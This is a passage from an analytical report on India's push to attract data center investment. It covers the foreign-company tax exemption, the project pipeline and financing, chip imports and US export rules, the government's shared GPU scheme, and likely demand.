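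Colocation tenants keep their own servers in someone else's data center. Taxmann, writing about the February bill, concluded that a foreign company that does this can't claim the exemption. The law requires the data center to provide its services using infrastructure that includes servers and storage, and it bars the foreign company from owning any of the data center's resources. Few companies would want to risk billions of dollars on the argument that a tenant's servers aren't the data center's resources.

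A foreign company could avoid the problem by having an Indian subsidiary lease the building, buy and run the servers, and charge the parent for their use. The parent would give up direct ownership of expensive chips, and the subsidiary would earn a taxable profit on their cost. Meta and CoreWeave, which plan to lease capacity from Reliance and AdaniConneX, may have to consider this kind of arrangement if they want the exemption.

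Control of the servers is harder to divide between the foreign and Indian companies than ownership, because a cloud company's engineers in Seattle can decide which programs run on a server in Hyderabad. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026), in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, warn that a foreign company with significant control over the servers could have a permanent establishment, and could then lose the exemption. In Taxmann's example, the Singapore company manages only virtual machines through software, while the Indian company controls the equipment. Even with this division, a tax officer could still ask who decides when to replace a failed chip or shut down a rack.

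Dani and colleagues, tax lawyers at the Indian firm Trilegal, also see risks outside the data center. A reseller could count as the foreign company's establishment in India if it regularly concludes contracts for the company or does most of the work to win them. So could employees the company sends to work for the reseller. Companies can plan around these problems, but the exemption is narrower than the phrase "tax holiday" suggests.

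### Lost revenue and Indian competitors

India gives up revenue only if it could have collected the tax and the company would have come anyway. Sidhu argues that the government exchanged a disputed tax claim for physical investment in India. That is a good deal when the data center would otherwise have gone to Singapore, since India gains the subsidiary's tax and loses nothing. India benefits less when the project was already under way, as with Microsoft's region in Hyderabad. If Microsoft qualifies there, any tax it saves is revenue that India gave up without getting another data center. Some of the saving may also go to foreign governments, because many countries let companies subtract tax paid abroad from their tax at home.

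Tax officials have their own reasons to dislike exemptions. The electronics ministry has separately proposed tax relief for data center developers as part of a national data center policy. A2Z Taxcorp's *CBDT seeks clarifications from MeitY on proposed tax incentives for data centres* quotes an unnamed source on that proposal: "The more exemptions you give, the more claims and litigation you create." The arguments over servers and resellers suggest the source had a point, though there would also have been disputes about permanent establishments without the exemption.

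Indian companies complained that the measure favored foreign companies. The Bharath Digital Infrastructure Association, which represents local data center operators, objected to the budget's description of Indian businesses as "resellers". Vaishnaw replied that the government would treat domestic and foreign investors equally, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*.

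His reply holds for companies that own data centers, because a foreign cloud company can claim the exemption whether it rents from Adani or from its own subsidiary, and both landlords pay the same tax. Adani, Reliance and other Indian owners may benefit if more foreign customers compete for their space. Sidhu expects this competition to raise rents, but he also expects cloud services to become cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with higher rents unless cloud companies accept lower margins.

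The reply doesn't help Indian companies that sell cloud services themselves, because only foreign companies can claim the exemption. In the worked example, an Indian company that did all the work for customers abroad would make the same total profit of 55 and pay about 13.8 in tax, while the American group would pay India only 3.8. But the American parent would also owe 8.4 at home on its profit of 40, at the US federal rate of 21 percent, which brings the group's total to 12.2. A group with its parent in a low-tax country would have a much bigger advantage. Indian cloud companies therefore have a fair complaint, though it is weaker against American rivals once US tax is counted.

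### Whether it has changed any investment decisions

There is little evidence that the exemption has prompted investment pledges. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all made theirs before the budget. The exemption could still have influenced Google's pledge, because the company had discussed Indian tax with officials long before the budget. None of the three immediately answered Reuters' questions about the measure, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online.

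Nara Lokesh, the information technology minister of Andhra Pradesh, said on 15 October 2025 that Google had wanted changes to state and central laws. The state's chief minister had raised them with Vaishnaw, Sitharaman and Modi, according to Lokmat Times' *Google will change Vizag's landscape like Microsoft transformed Hyderabad* (2025). CIO Insider's *Google to Invest $10 Billion in Data Center in South India* (2025) reports that Lokesh also said the central government had confirmed how it would tax the data center and that there would be no backdated tax. In January 2026, before the budget, he said that clarity on tax and regulation had been central to Google's decision, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Speed Is Andhra Pradesh's Investment Edge, IT Minister Lokesh Says*.

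Lokesh has an interest in claiming credit, and Google may have wanted clarity without making it a condition. The government also probably had not promised Google the exemption in its final form, because shortly before the budget officials were still saying that their planned guidance on permanent establishments would probably not exempt any income. Most likely, Google received some assurance about tax in 2025, which made it easier to commit, and the government later turned the idea into a general and more generous law.

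Better evidence would come from companies that chose India after February 2026 to serve customers in other countries. Meta signed its agreement with Reliance in June, after the budget, but it had other reasons to build in India, where it has hundreds of millions of users, and it doesn't appear to have publicly credited the exemption. Tax advisers have been more enthusiastic. A speaker on the accounting firm EY's podcast *Episode 8 Budget 2026 tax proposals and opportunities in India data centers* (2026) called tax certainty "critical" for foreign companies making huge investments. He also praised India's telecom network and undersea cables, which would attract data centers whatever the tax rules.

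### State incentives and faster approvals

Indian states compete for data centers with their own incentives, commonly cheaper land and relief from stamp duty (a tax on property deals) or state electricity taxes. These benefits start during construction or when the site opens, while the income tax exemption helps only once a company makes a profit.

Andhra Pradesh has gone further by letting large data centers hold their own power distribution licenses, which normally belong to utilities. To qualify, a developer needs a connected load of at least 300 MW, which can be spread across several sites in the state. Google's project has already received approval, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh government grants power distribution licence to Google's data centre* (2026). The threshold excludes most companies, since 300 MW is more than India's data center industry added in the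 first half of 2026.

Andhra Pradesh also promotes itself to investors as quick to act. Lokesh first met Google's team in September 2024, and the company signed its agreement with the state 13 months later. He says each major project has a WhatsApp group where ministers, senior officials and company representatives deal with problems as they come up. This may work well for a few favored projects, but it depends on ministers' personal attention and would be hard to extend to hundreds of smaller ones.

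Competition between states helps India if it makes permits faster or brings in a company that would otherwise have gone abroad. But a subsidy that only moves a project from Karnataka to Andhra Pradesh costs public money and adds nothing to the national total, so Lokesh's claim in January that "when states compete, India wins" is only sometimes true. The two states have already argued in public over the subsidies for Google, as The News Minute reported in *Inside the subsidies for Google's Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*.

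The central government gave data centers "infrastructure status", which helps them get longer and cheaper loans, and relaxed some land-use rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Unveils 20-Year Tax Break to Woo Global Data Centers* (2026). Broader reform is less advanced. PwC's *Transforming India trusted global data hub* says that the electronics ministry's draft data center policy and the telecom regulator's recommendations both point toward simpler approvals.

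Chambers and Partners' *Data Centre SEZ Framework under the Finance Bill 2026* also describes a proposal for data center special economic zones, which would simplify approvals for developers and operators. The Press Information Bureau's budget note doesn't mention these zones, so the proposal may not have official backing. States control most decisions about land and water, so developers would still need state permits even if the central government sped up its own approvals.

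## How a pledge becomes a working data center

Companies have announced far more data centers in India than they are building. At the end of 2025, 322 MW of capacity was under construction and 8,300 MW was at an earlier stage, according to Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025*. A developer, the company that builds and owns the site, needs land, permits, electricity, a tenant and money to finish a data center. Trouble with any of these can delay or shrink the project.

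### From announcement to the first servers

A project usually becomes public when a company signs a memorandum of understanding with a state. The company says how much it hopes to invest and how many jobs it will create, and the state offers land and incentives. These memoranda are rarely binding, so a company can build less than it promised, or nothing, with little penalty.

The developer then secures land. Knight Frank calls a project "early stage" if it has land but is still waiting for permits or power. About 5.4 GW, nearly two thirds of the 8.3 GW pipeline, is at this stage, according to IANS's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026). Some developers around Mumbai buy land early so that they can build quickly when a hyperscaler needs space, but they may never build on it if the hyperscaler goes elsewhere.

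Next, a developer may need up to 30 separate clearances, for land use, the environment and security, which can add several months. Getting power is harder, and Knight Frank considers it the main constraint. In the year to March 2025, India completed 42 percent less new transmission line than it had planned. In webindia123's *Grid connectivity, land and water availability key hurdles*, Ashish Mittal of the consultancy Crisil Intelligence also listed grid connections first among the industry's problems, ahead of sites and water. He wants faster help from the states rather than new policies.

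Knight Frank counts a project as "committed" once it has both power and planning permits, even if work on the site hasn't started. This standard is much stricter than a company's public commitment, and only 2.9 GW meets it.

Most developers also want a tenant before they build, because lenders need to know who will pay the rent. According to the rating agency Crisil, tenants have signed long-term contracts for nearly half of the roughly 6 GW of upcoming capacity and for more than 95 percent of what is under construction (Business Standard, *India's data centre sector to draw ₹3 trillion investment by FY30*, 2026). A signed tenant is therefore a much better sign that a project will go ahead than a memorandum with a state. Projects also shrink at this stage, as with TCS's plan for a gigawatt, of which OpenAI has so far agreed to only 100 MW.

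Comparing the capacity under construction with the rate at which new capacity opens gives an estimate of construction time. IANS's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026) cites Cushman & Wakefield figures of 509 MW under construction in mid-2026 and 178 MW opened in the previous six months. At that pace, the average phase would spend about 17 months under construction. Knight Frank's figures for 2025 give about 10 months. Very large sites take longer, and KPMG warns that a shortage of transformers, which convert high-voltage power from the grid, could delay construction.

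| Step | Time | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before the state agreement | 13 months | Google in Visakhapatnam |
| State agreement to ground-breaking | 6 months | Google in Visakhapatnam |
| Construction of an average phase | 10 to 17 months | Estimates from national figures |
| Construction of a gigawatt site's first phase | 24 to 30 months | Google's plan |
| First meeting to first operations | About 4 years | Google's plan |

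When the building is ready, the developer connects it to the grid and tests the cooling and backup power. The tenant then installs its servers, which can take a while. According to Knight Frank, an average of 23 percent of the capacity for rent in Hyderabad was empty in 2025 because developers had built ahead of the demand they expect from AI.

### How earlier promises turned out

Indian states have long announced huge totals at investment summits. Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, collected pledges of about ₹33.5 lakh crore in February 2023. A year later, it held a ground-breaking ceremony for projects worth a little over ₹10 lakh crore, about 30 percent of the total. The second figure is the state's own count of the full promised value of projects that were ready to start. Companies had spent much less by then.

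A rough calculation for data centers gives a similar share. CBRE counts about $173 billion of investment commitments in India since 2021, including $38 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026). IANS's *India’s data centre capacity to grow 30 pc in 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 portion at $56.4 billion. That leaves about $79 billion that companies promised by the end of 2024.

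India has added about 1.4 GW of data center capacity since 2020, which would cost a little over $9 billion to build at KPMG's price for Mumbai. The rating agency CareEdge expects tenants to spend nearly twice as much on IT equipment as developers spend on their sites, according to Lokmat Times' *Indian Data Centre capacity set to reach 4 GW by FY30*. If the same ratio held over the past few years, the working data centers and their equipment cost about $28 billion, a little over a third of the older commitments and a sixth of the full $173 billion. Many of the remaining projects are late or still under way rather than abandoned, so these shares will rise.

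Short-term forecasts of capacity have been much more accurate than pledges. Crisil's *Data centres to log Rs 45000 crore investments in three fiscals* (2023) predicted about 1,700 MW by March 2026. Crisil's latest outlook implies that the true figure was about 1,500 MW, while KPMG puts it at 1,900 MW, so the forecast was off by about 12 percent at most. Tech Observer reported that JLL expected 1,521 MW by the end of 2026. India passed that mark by June, when JLL counted about 1,600 MW, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). These forecasts looked only two or three years ahead, and many of the buildings were probably already planned or under construction when the forecasts were made.

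### How much capacity opens each year

The table shows each firm's estimate of the megawatts India added. The Savills figure for 2023 is a range that The Realty Today gives for a typical year between 2022 and 2025.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, years starting in April | 122 | 600 | 400 | – |
| Savills | 150–250 | 191 | 387 | 258 |
| Knight Frank | – | 362 | 372 | – |
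| CBRE | – | About 170 | 440 | 130 |
| Cushman & Wakefield | – | – | – | 178 |
| JLL | – | – | – | 85 |

KPMG's figure of 600 MW for 2024 is far above the other counts and may include sites that KPMG missed in earlier years. KPMG also claims more than 500 MW for the latest year, although its own totals rise by only 400 MW.

For the first half of 2026, Savills' count is three times JLL's. Much of the difference between firms' counts seems to come from smaller markets. CBRE places 94 percent of its 130 MW in Mumbai (about 122 MW), while Savills places 55 percent of its 258 MW there (about 142 MW). Their counts differ by only about 20 MW in Mumbai but by more than 100 MW in the rest of the country. Savills includes smaller cities such as Lucknow and Jaipur, while Cushman & Wakefield covers only the seven largest markets. Firms can also disagree about when a partly finished building counts as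 open.

The counts for 2025 are closer together, at around 400 MW. With servers included, that much capacity costs about $8 billion, so spending $200 billion at the 2025 pace would take about 25 years. Savills expects more than 600 MW in 2026. CBRE cut its forecast for the year from nearly 500 MW in April to a little over 330 MW in October.

Estimates of future capacity differ even more. Cushman & Wakefield counts 3,351 MW in planning, on top of the 509 MW under construction, and expects all of it by 2030. Knight Frank's 8.3 GW is more than twice as much because it includes sites that have land but no permits or power. S&P Global Ratings puts the planned capacity at 2.7 times what already exists, according to The New Indian Express' *Data centres in India see shift in foreign investment* (2026).

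India's projects are also at an earlier stage than those in neighboring markets. According to Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026), developers are already building 18 percent of the capacity in the Asia-Pacific pipeline but only 13 percent of India's. The planned sites are getting bigger. IANS's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026) reports that 27 of the 80 facilities in Knight Frank's latest pipeline are above 100 MW, up from 15 in 2025. Waiting for a grid connection at a site that large holds up more of the national total than it would at a smaller one.

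Some forecasts for 2030 are hard to believe. Savills expects more than 7 GW by then, but it also expects India to add an average of 350 to 500 MW a year, which would bring the total to about 4 GW at most. Crisil now forecasts 7.5 GW by March 2030. A year earlier, it expected 2.3 to 2.5 GW by March 2028, according to Infrastructure Today's *India’s Data Centre Revenue to Hit ₹200 Billion By FY2028*. If both forecasts were right, India would have to add 5 GW in two years. According to Makhana Mornings' *India data centre forecast* (2026), Crisil's new figure covers only third-party colocation centers. Data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves would add to that total.

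### Who pays

KPMG counted more than $120 billion of commitments by the end of March 2026:

- $50 to $55 billion from hyperscalers
- $40 to $50 billion from large Indian conglomerates
- $19 to $20 billion from global data center operators
- $10 to $11 billion from Indian data center operators

The conglomerates' share is surprisingly low, since Reliance and Adani had promised about $210 billion between them the month before. CBRE's count is similar, with 38 percent of its $173 billion, or about $66 billion, coming from Indian investors. Neither firm seems to have counted more than a third of what Reliance and Adani promised. The firms may have included only projects with a known site and size.

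Hyperscalers can pay for their buildings and servers from profits, though they increasingly borrow. Conglomerates can use profits from their other businesses, sell shares or borrow. An independent operator has fewer options and usually combines its owners' money (equity) with bank loans, which it repays from rent. Once the site is full and the rent is steady, it can replace the loans with bonds and use its bank credit for the next project.

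An operator can borrow only part of what a data center costs to build, even excluding the tenants' servers, because rent supports a limited amount of debt. KPMG's figures imply that Indian data centers earn about $0.9 million per megawatt a year, or $90 million for a 100 MW site. CareEdge expects EBITDA margins of 40 to 42 percent, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity To Reach 4 GW By FY30*, which would give the site an EBITDA of about $37 million. Crisil's 2025 outlook put operators' debt at 4.6 to 4.7 times EBITDA. At that ratio, the operator could borrow about $170 million for a site that would cost $660 million to build.

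The owners would have to provide the other $490 million or borrow more than the industry usually does. New sites with long AI contracts probably earn more than this average, which includes old and partly empty buildings. Still, the gap helps explain why CareEdge emphasizes strong owners and large equity investments and expects debt to stay high.

Borrowing more would also make delays more expensive. If the operator borrowed half the cost at 9 percent, it would owe about $30 million a year in interest. If the finished building then had no electricity for a year, the operator would still owe that interest but earn no rent.

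Foreign funds provide some of the missing equity. They used to buy whole companies more often, but S&P says they now prefer minority stakes and loans, including convertible debt, which the lender can exchange for shares. These deals get money into India quickly and avoid the complicated rules for a full takeover. TPG's 49 percent share of HyperVault, the TCS data center unit, is one such minority stake.

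Contracts have also become longer, which reassures lenders. They now last 15 to 20 years, up from 10 to 12, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). Crisil expects tenants to stay because moving is expensive, but it concedes there is little history of renewals to judge by. A tenant that replaces its chips every six years would have to buy new ones two or three times during a 20-year contract, so rent payments depend on its ability to keep investing.

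If an AI tenant leaves, the owner could still rent the space for ordinary servers. KPMG says most new sites can take both kinds. Converting existing sites for AI is harder, since only 25 to 30 percent of India's current capacity could be upgraded.

### The fall in AI shares

Funding for AI became less certain in the fall of 2026. On 5 November the S&P 500 stock index fell 4.4 percent after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Later that month, data center operators, chipmakers and server manufacturers were under pressure because investors doubted that the spending would pay off, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* (2026). Reuters reported that the Bank of England also warned in November that borrowing for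 AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The bank was concerned that complex, opaque financing could help financial problems spread.

The fall soon reached Indian shares. Sterlite Technologies and HFCL, which make fiber-optic cable, lost up to 29 percent in a month, according to Business Standard's *AI sell-off hits Indian smallcaps* (2026). E2E Networks, which rents out GPUs, fell by 5 percent on 23 November, after the Nasdaq dropped steeply the previous Friday, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI शेयरों में मचा हाहाकार!* (2026). Without the exchange's 5 percent daily limit, the price might have fallen further.

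But the Indian market did not turn against technology. An index of Indian companies linked to AI lost 3.8 percent in October, less than the Nasdaq did, while Indian IT services companies gained 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). Dhruvaraj's *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns* (2026) explains that investors were moving money into IT services because they worried about returns on AI and the rising debt of American technology companies. TCS is the largest Indian IT services company, so the shift may make it easier for TCS to pay for HyperVault.

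Share prices are a poor guide to whether banks will lend or developers will keep building. The Indian evidence on both is limited but fairly reassuring. Demand for Jio's shares was strong in late October, and AdaniConneX was still discussing its $1.5 billion loan with foreign banks in November. If the banks agree to the loan, its interest rate will be a clearer sign of whether they have become nervous.

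Google, Microsoft and Amazon could continue in India even if lenders withdrew, because their plans there are small next to their profits. They might still slow down if shareholders demanded it. Independent operators without tenants would have more trouble, since they have neither rent nor a rich parent company. A signed tenant protects an operator only partly. CoreWeave, which plans to lease 240 MW from AdaniConneX, has borrowed heavily to buy its chips, so a credit squeeze could reduce AdaniConneX's rental income as well as its ability to borrow.

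The Bank of England's warning matters most for developers that need to refinance. AdaniConneX's subsidiaries must eventually replace their $800 million bridge loan for the Telangana projects. If foreign banks lost money on AI loans elsewhere, they could charge more for the new loan or refuse it, even if demand for data centers in India stayed strong.

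## Chips, imports and paying customers

The chips and servers in an AI data center cost about five times as much as the building, power equipment and cooling combined, and India imports nearly all of them. If India attracts the $200 billion, most of it will go to suppliers abroad.

### What one megawatt costs

The Japanese bank Nomura estimates that building a data center in India costs $6 million to $7 million per megawatt, excluding land and computing equipment (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's data-centre allure costs at least a third lower*). In the United States and Europe, it costs $10 million to $14 million. Power and cooling systems typically make up about two thirds of the construction cost.

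Land adds little to the cost of a data center. *Powering India's Mega AI Campuses* (Pillai, 2026) lists the Google site in Visakhapatnam at 480 acres for 1 GW. At ₹5 crore an acre, which is only a guess for land outside a big city, the land would cost about $250,000 per megawatt.

*What goes into the making of a data center*, by the investment firm Marcellus, puts the total cost of a 1 GW site with Nvidia GPUs at roughly $50 billion, of which Nvidia receives $30 to $35 billion for chips and servers. The table combines these figures, using the midpoint of each range.

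| Part | Cost per MW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Land | $0.25m | Under 1% |
| Building | $2.2m | 6% |
| Power and cooling | $4.3m | 11% |
| Chips and servers | $32.5m | 83% |
| **Total** | **About $39m** | |

Google and Amazon design their own chips, which Marcellus estimates brings their cost for 1 GW below $40 billion, a saving of at least $10 billion. Even so, the $15 billion Google has promised is too little to fill its 1 GW hub with AI servers. Construction would cost about $6.5 billion, leaving $8.5 billion for cables, power lines, chips and servers. The chips and servers alone could cost over $20 billion. Google probably plans to fill the hub gradually or spend more than it has promised.

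### How much would go to imports

The next table estimates how much of the $200 billion would be spent on imports, depending on what companies build. It assumes that they import all the chips and servers and half of the power and cooling equipment. For ordinary data centers, it uses CareEdge's estimate that IT equipment costs nearly twice as much as the site.

| What the money buys | Cost per MW | Capacity | Imports |
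|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers with Nvidia chips | $39m | 5 GW | $177bn (88%) |
| AI data centers with Google's or Amazon's chips | $29m | 7 GW | $169bn (84%) |
| Ordinary data centers with servers | $20m | 10 GW | $153bn (77%) |
| Sites without servers | $7m | 30 GW | $64bn (32%) |

If the $200 billion pays for fully equipped data centers, India would probably import $150 to $180 billion of equipment. The imported share would be lower if the total also includes power plants, because local construction makes up more of their cost.

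These imports don't necessarily reduce India's supply of dollars. When Google ships its own servers to Visakhapatnam, the investment offsets the import. Reliance is more exposed to the exchange rate because it earns much of its money in rupees.

### American chips and American rules

Nvidia designs its GPUs in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The main alternatives, from AMD, Intel and Google, are also American designs, so US export law can restrict all of them.

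India has mostly escaped these restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that India and many other countries could buy. The US government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WebIndia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026).

The same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), created a new license requirement for exporters sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The rule also restored older license requirements for three groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).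 India is in none of these groups. That gives an Indian operator such as Reliance an advantage over a Malaysian one, though it may not last, because the US commerce secretary can add countries to the list and the bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion.

The rule also limits whom Indian data centers can serve. A data center needs a license for its chips if it gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, or about 1 MW of servers. Three weeks earlier, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* had predicted that Chinese AI developers, who are short of chips, would want to rent India's spare capacity as long as US rules allowed it. Without a license, data centers can now rent them only small amounts, except for running recommendation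 systems, such as those in shopping apps.

Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use its software to verify where their chips are. This probably applies to Indian companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks.

Indian buyers may find it harder to get a place in Nvidia's queue than to comply with export law. The Core's *India’s Data Centre Dream Faces A Supply Chain Reckoning* (2026), an opinion article, points out that large American hyperscalers have had priority in the queue, so an Indian company that builds 100 MW can't be sure of getting enough chips to fill it. This matters less for the Google and Microsoft sites, because those companies buy chips for their data centers worldwide and decide where to put them.

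### What India makes itself

Vaishnaw said on 17 June that he wants India to make "all the major electronic components" of AI data centers. He was speaking at the opening of a Pune factory owned by Jabil, the American manufacturer that also plans an alliance with Adani. ANI's *AI Data Centres* (2026) reports that the plant has begun producing data center components but gives no volumes. Indian companies such as Netweb Technologies already assemble AI servers around imported chips.

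| Equipment | Made in India now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | None | No factory advanced enough |
| Servers and racks | Some assembly; components at Jabil's Pune plant | Google's plant in Visakhapatnam; Adani and Jabil |
| Low- and medium-voltage switchgear | Mostly | – |
| High-voltage switchgear for large sites | Little | – |
| Transformers | Some, with imported core steel | More core steel from JSW, in the year to March 2028 |
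| Liquid cooling | Almost none | Cooling equipment from Adani and Jabil |

The power and cooling entries draw mainly on The Core, which reports that buyers of core electrical equipment often wait more than a year. Some developers accept transformers early and store them on site to keep their place in the queue. Besides its plans with Jabil, Adani has named inverters and grid systems as areas for possible manufacturing partnerships, according to EconoTimes' *India's AI Data-Center Push Could Benefit Power and Electronics Suppliers* (2026). Indian factories also need parts from China, and Rhodium Group expects Beijing to use that dependence as leverage.

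India is further from making the chips. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects with a combined investment of ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $17 billion), and three are in commercial production, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). By early August, the government had approved a second phase of the program, Semicon 2.0, which should expand capacity and build up suppliers, as Open Magazine's *India's $20 Billion Chip Bet Enters Next Phase* reported.

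India's approved chip plants will not supply AI data centers with GPUs soon. Many package and test chips instead of making them. The largest factory, which Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat, will use 28-nanometer and older technology, several generations behind that used for Nvidia's GPUs. Its chips could go into power supplies or cooling controls.

Local assembly would reduce imports only a little, because most of a server's value is in its processors and memory. If Indian factories captured a tenth of the value of chips and servers, imports for $200 billion of Nvidia-based data centers would fall from $177 billion to about $160 billion. This reduction would still give Indian industry $17 billion of extra business, as much as the total investment in the 12 semiconductor projects.

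### The government's shared GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission's "shared computing facility" is a purchasing scheme rather than a building. Private companies bid to supply GPU time from their own data centers, and the lowest bid sets the price for each type of chip. Users apply for time, and the government pays part of the bill.

In March 2026 the scheme had 38,231 GPUs from 14 providers, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta (Construction World, *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*; Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Pillai also counts 1,050 of Google's AI chips. After three bidding rounds, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per GPU hour overall and about ₹140 for an H100. Users pay an average of ₹65 per hour, about a third of the world price, and the government covers the remaining ₹50 or so.

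The GPUs are underused despite low prices. A senior official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government told parliament in August that it had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU hours, which 38,231 GPUs running nonstop could supply in about ten days.

The figure may leave out the 20 AI models that the mission supports separately. Developers have already released several, including two from Sarvam AI with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Even if training each of the 20 models used 1,000 GPUs nonstop for a year, together they would need only about half of the scheme's yearly capacity.

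Idle GPUs are a serious problem for the providers. At ₹140 an hour, an H100 that runs all year earns about $12,900. Assuming a rough cost of $35,000, including its share of the server, the chip would take almost three years to pay for itself, before electricity, staff and interest. If it were rented only half the time, it would take more than five years, and much faster chips would be available by then. The providers therefore asked to sell spare time abroad at higher commercial rates, and the government agreed.

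The government has also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it to users, which moves the risk of low demand from providers to taxpayers. At the average bid so far, using 10,000 GPUs nonstop for five years would cost about ₹5,000 crore. That is more than the ₹4,568 crore the mission originally set aside for all computing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), though users' fees would cover part of the cost.

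In February, the government promised to add 20,000 GPUs within weeks. Eight months later, 10,000 of them were still in a bidding round. The delay has probably done little harm, because so many of the existing GPUs are idle.

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government should spend less on GPUs, which quickly lose value, and more on collecting data in India's many languages. The low uptake supports his case, because if startups leave GPUs idle at a third of the world price, something else must be holding them back, perhaps a lack of data, skilled people or customers.

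The scheme is small next to the private plans. If all its chips were H100s, they would draw about 50 MW, 1 percent of the 5 GW that $200 billion would buy. On the same assumption, Reliance's first 120 MW at Jamnagar would have more than five times as much computing power.

### Who will rent the new capacity

Idle public GPUs are poor evidence about demand from hyperscalers, which rent most of the data center space. Customers took up 101 MW of capacity in India in the first half of 2026, more than the 85 MW that newly opened, according to JLL figures in Dhruvaraj's article. Hyperscale projects accounted for 82 percent of the capacity taken up. Vacancy had fallen to 12.9 percent by the end of 2025, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures in Construction World's *India Data Centre Pipeline Reaches 3.1 GW*.

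Indian companies are also moving out of their own server rooms and into rented data center space. SBI, the country's largest bank, says financial companies and outsourcing firms are doing this to save money and comply with regulations. Data storage rules make this demand fairly reliable, but it is mostly for ordinary computing, and some of it comes from companies only moving existing servers within India.

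The amounts needed to justify $200 billion are much larger. For 5 GW of Nvidia-based data centers, writing off the chips over six years and the sites over 20 would cost about $29 billion a year, and electricity would cost another $3.6 billion. Customers would have to pay about $33 billion a year to cover this, before staff, interest or profit. IDC forecasts $45.7 billion of public cloud spending in India in 2030, and much of that will go to software subscriptions. Indian customers alone are therefore unlikely to use this much AI capacity by 2030.

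Rhodium Group reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It says India's computing capacity is "severely underutilized at home" and expects the new data centers to serve mainly global cloud companies, because American demand exceeds American capacity. The contracts with Meta, CoreWeave and OpenAI fit this view. Foreign AI companies could use several gigawatts of Indian capacity if they keep growing, but they can also choose many other countries.

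Companies without such customers risk overbuilding. The Core compares India with western China, where government-backed data centers ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity despite having state companies as tenants. In *India's AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test*, Forrester doubts that business demand will grow fast enough to justify gigawatt plans. Forecasts for India's capacity in 2030 range from Nomura's 7 GW to the investment bank Jefferies' 17 GW (cited in Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres*, 2025). If companies build for the high forecast and demand matches the low one, more than half of the capacity will be unused.

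Most developers can still avoid the worst losses because they buy chips last. A company without tenants can leave a site half finished or a hall empty and save over 80 percent of the cost of an AI data center. Reliance's first 120 MW is riskier because the company is already installing GPUs there and has named no outside tenant.

### What India would keep

Of $200 billion spent on Nvidia-based data centers, about $23 billion would go to Indian landowners, builders and equipment makers. Once running, a 1 GW site would spend about $700 million a year on electricity, mostly from Indian suppliers. If a foreign cloud company's Indian subsidiary owned the site and its servers, the 15 percent safe harbour margin would give the subsidiary a profit of nearly $1 billion a year. India would collect about $240 million of this in tax, and the rest could leave the country as dividends. The site would also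 create some jobs, but few relative to its cost.

Strong demand would not increase these amounts much. The foreign parent would keep the extra profit from customers abroad, and the exemption would shield that profit from Indian tax. India would gain more if its own companies used the computing to become more productive or sold AI services themselves. The Core argues in another article that the government should support Indian platforms for this reason.

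Ownership would matter even more in a glut. A foreign parent that pays its subsidiary's costs plus 15 percent would bear the loss on idle servers, and India would still collect its tax until the parent closed the site or cut back. If Reliance, Adani or a smaller Indian operator built too much, its shareholders and lenders would take the loss. Indian ownership therefore keeps more of both the profits and the losses in the country.

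## How much electricity the data centers would need

If the $200 billion pays for fully equipped AI data centers, they will use about 50 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, around 3 percent of what India supplied in the year to March 2026. If investors pay only for the sites and tenants buy the servers, the same money could fund data centers that use almost six times as much. Official forecasts of demand vary nearly as widely, partly because they count different things.

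### From dollars to gigawatts

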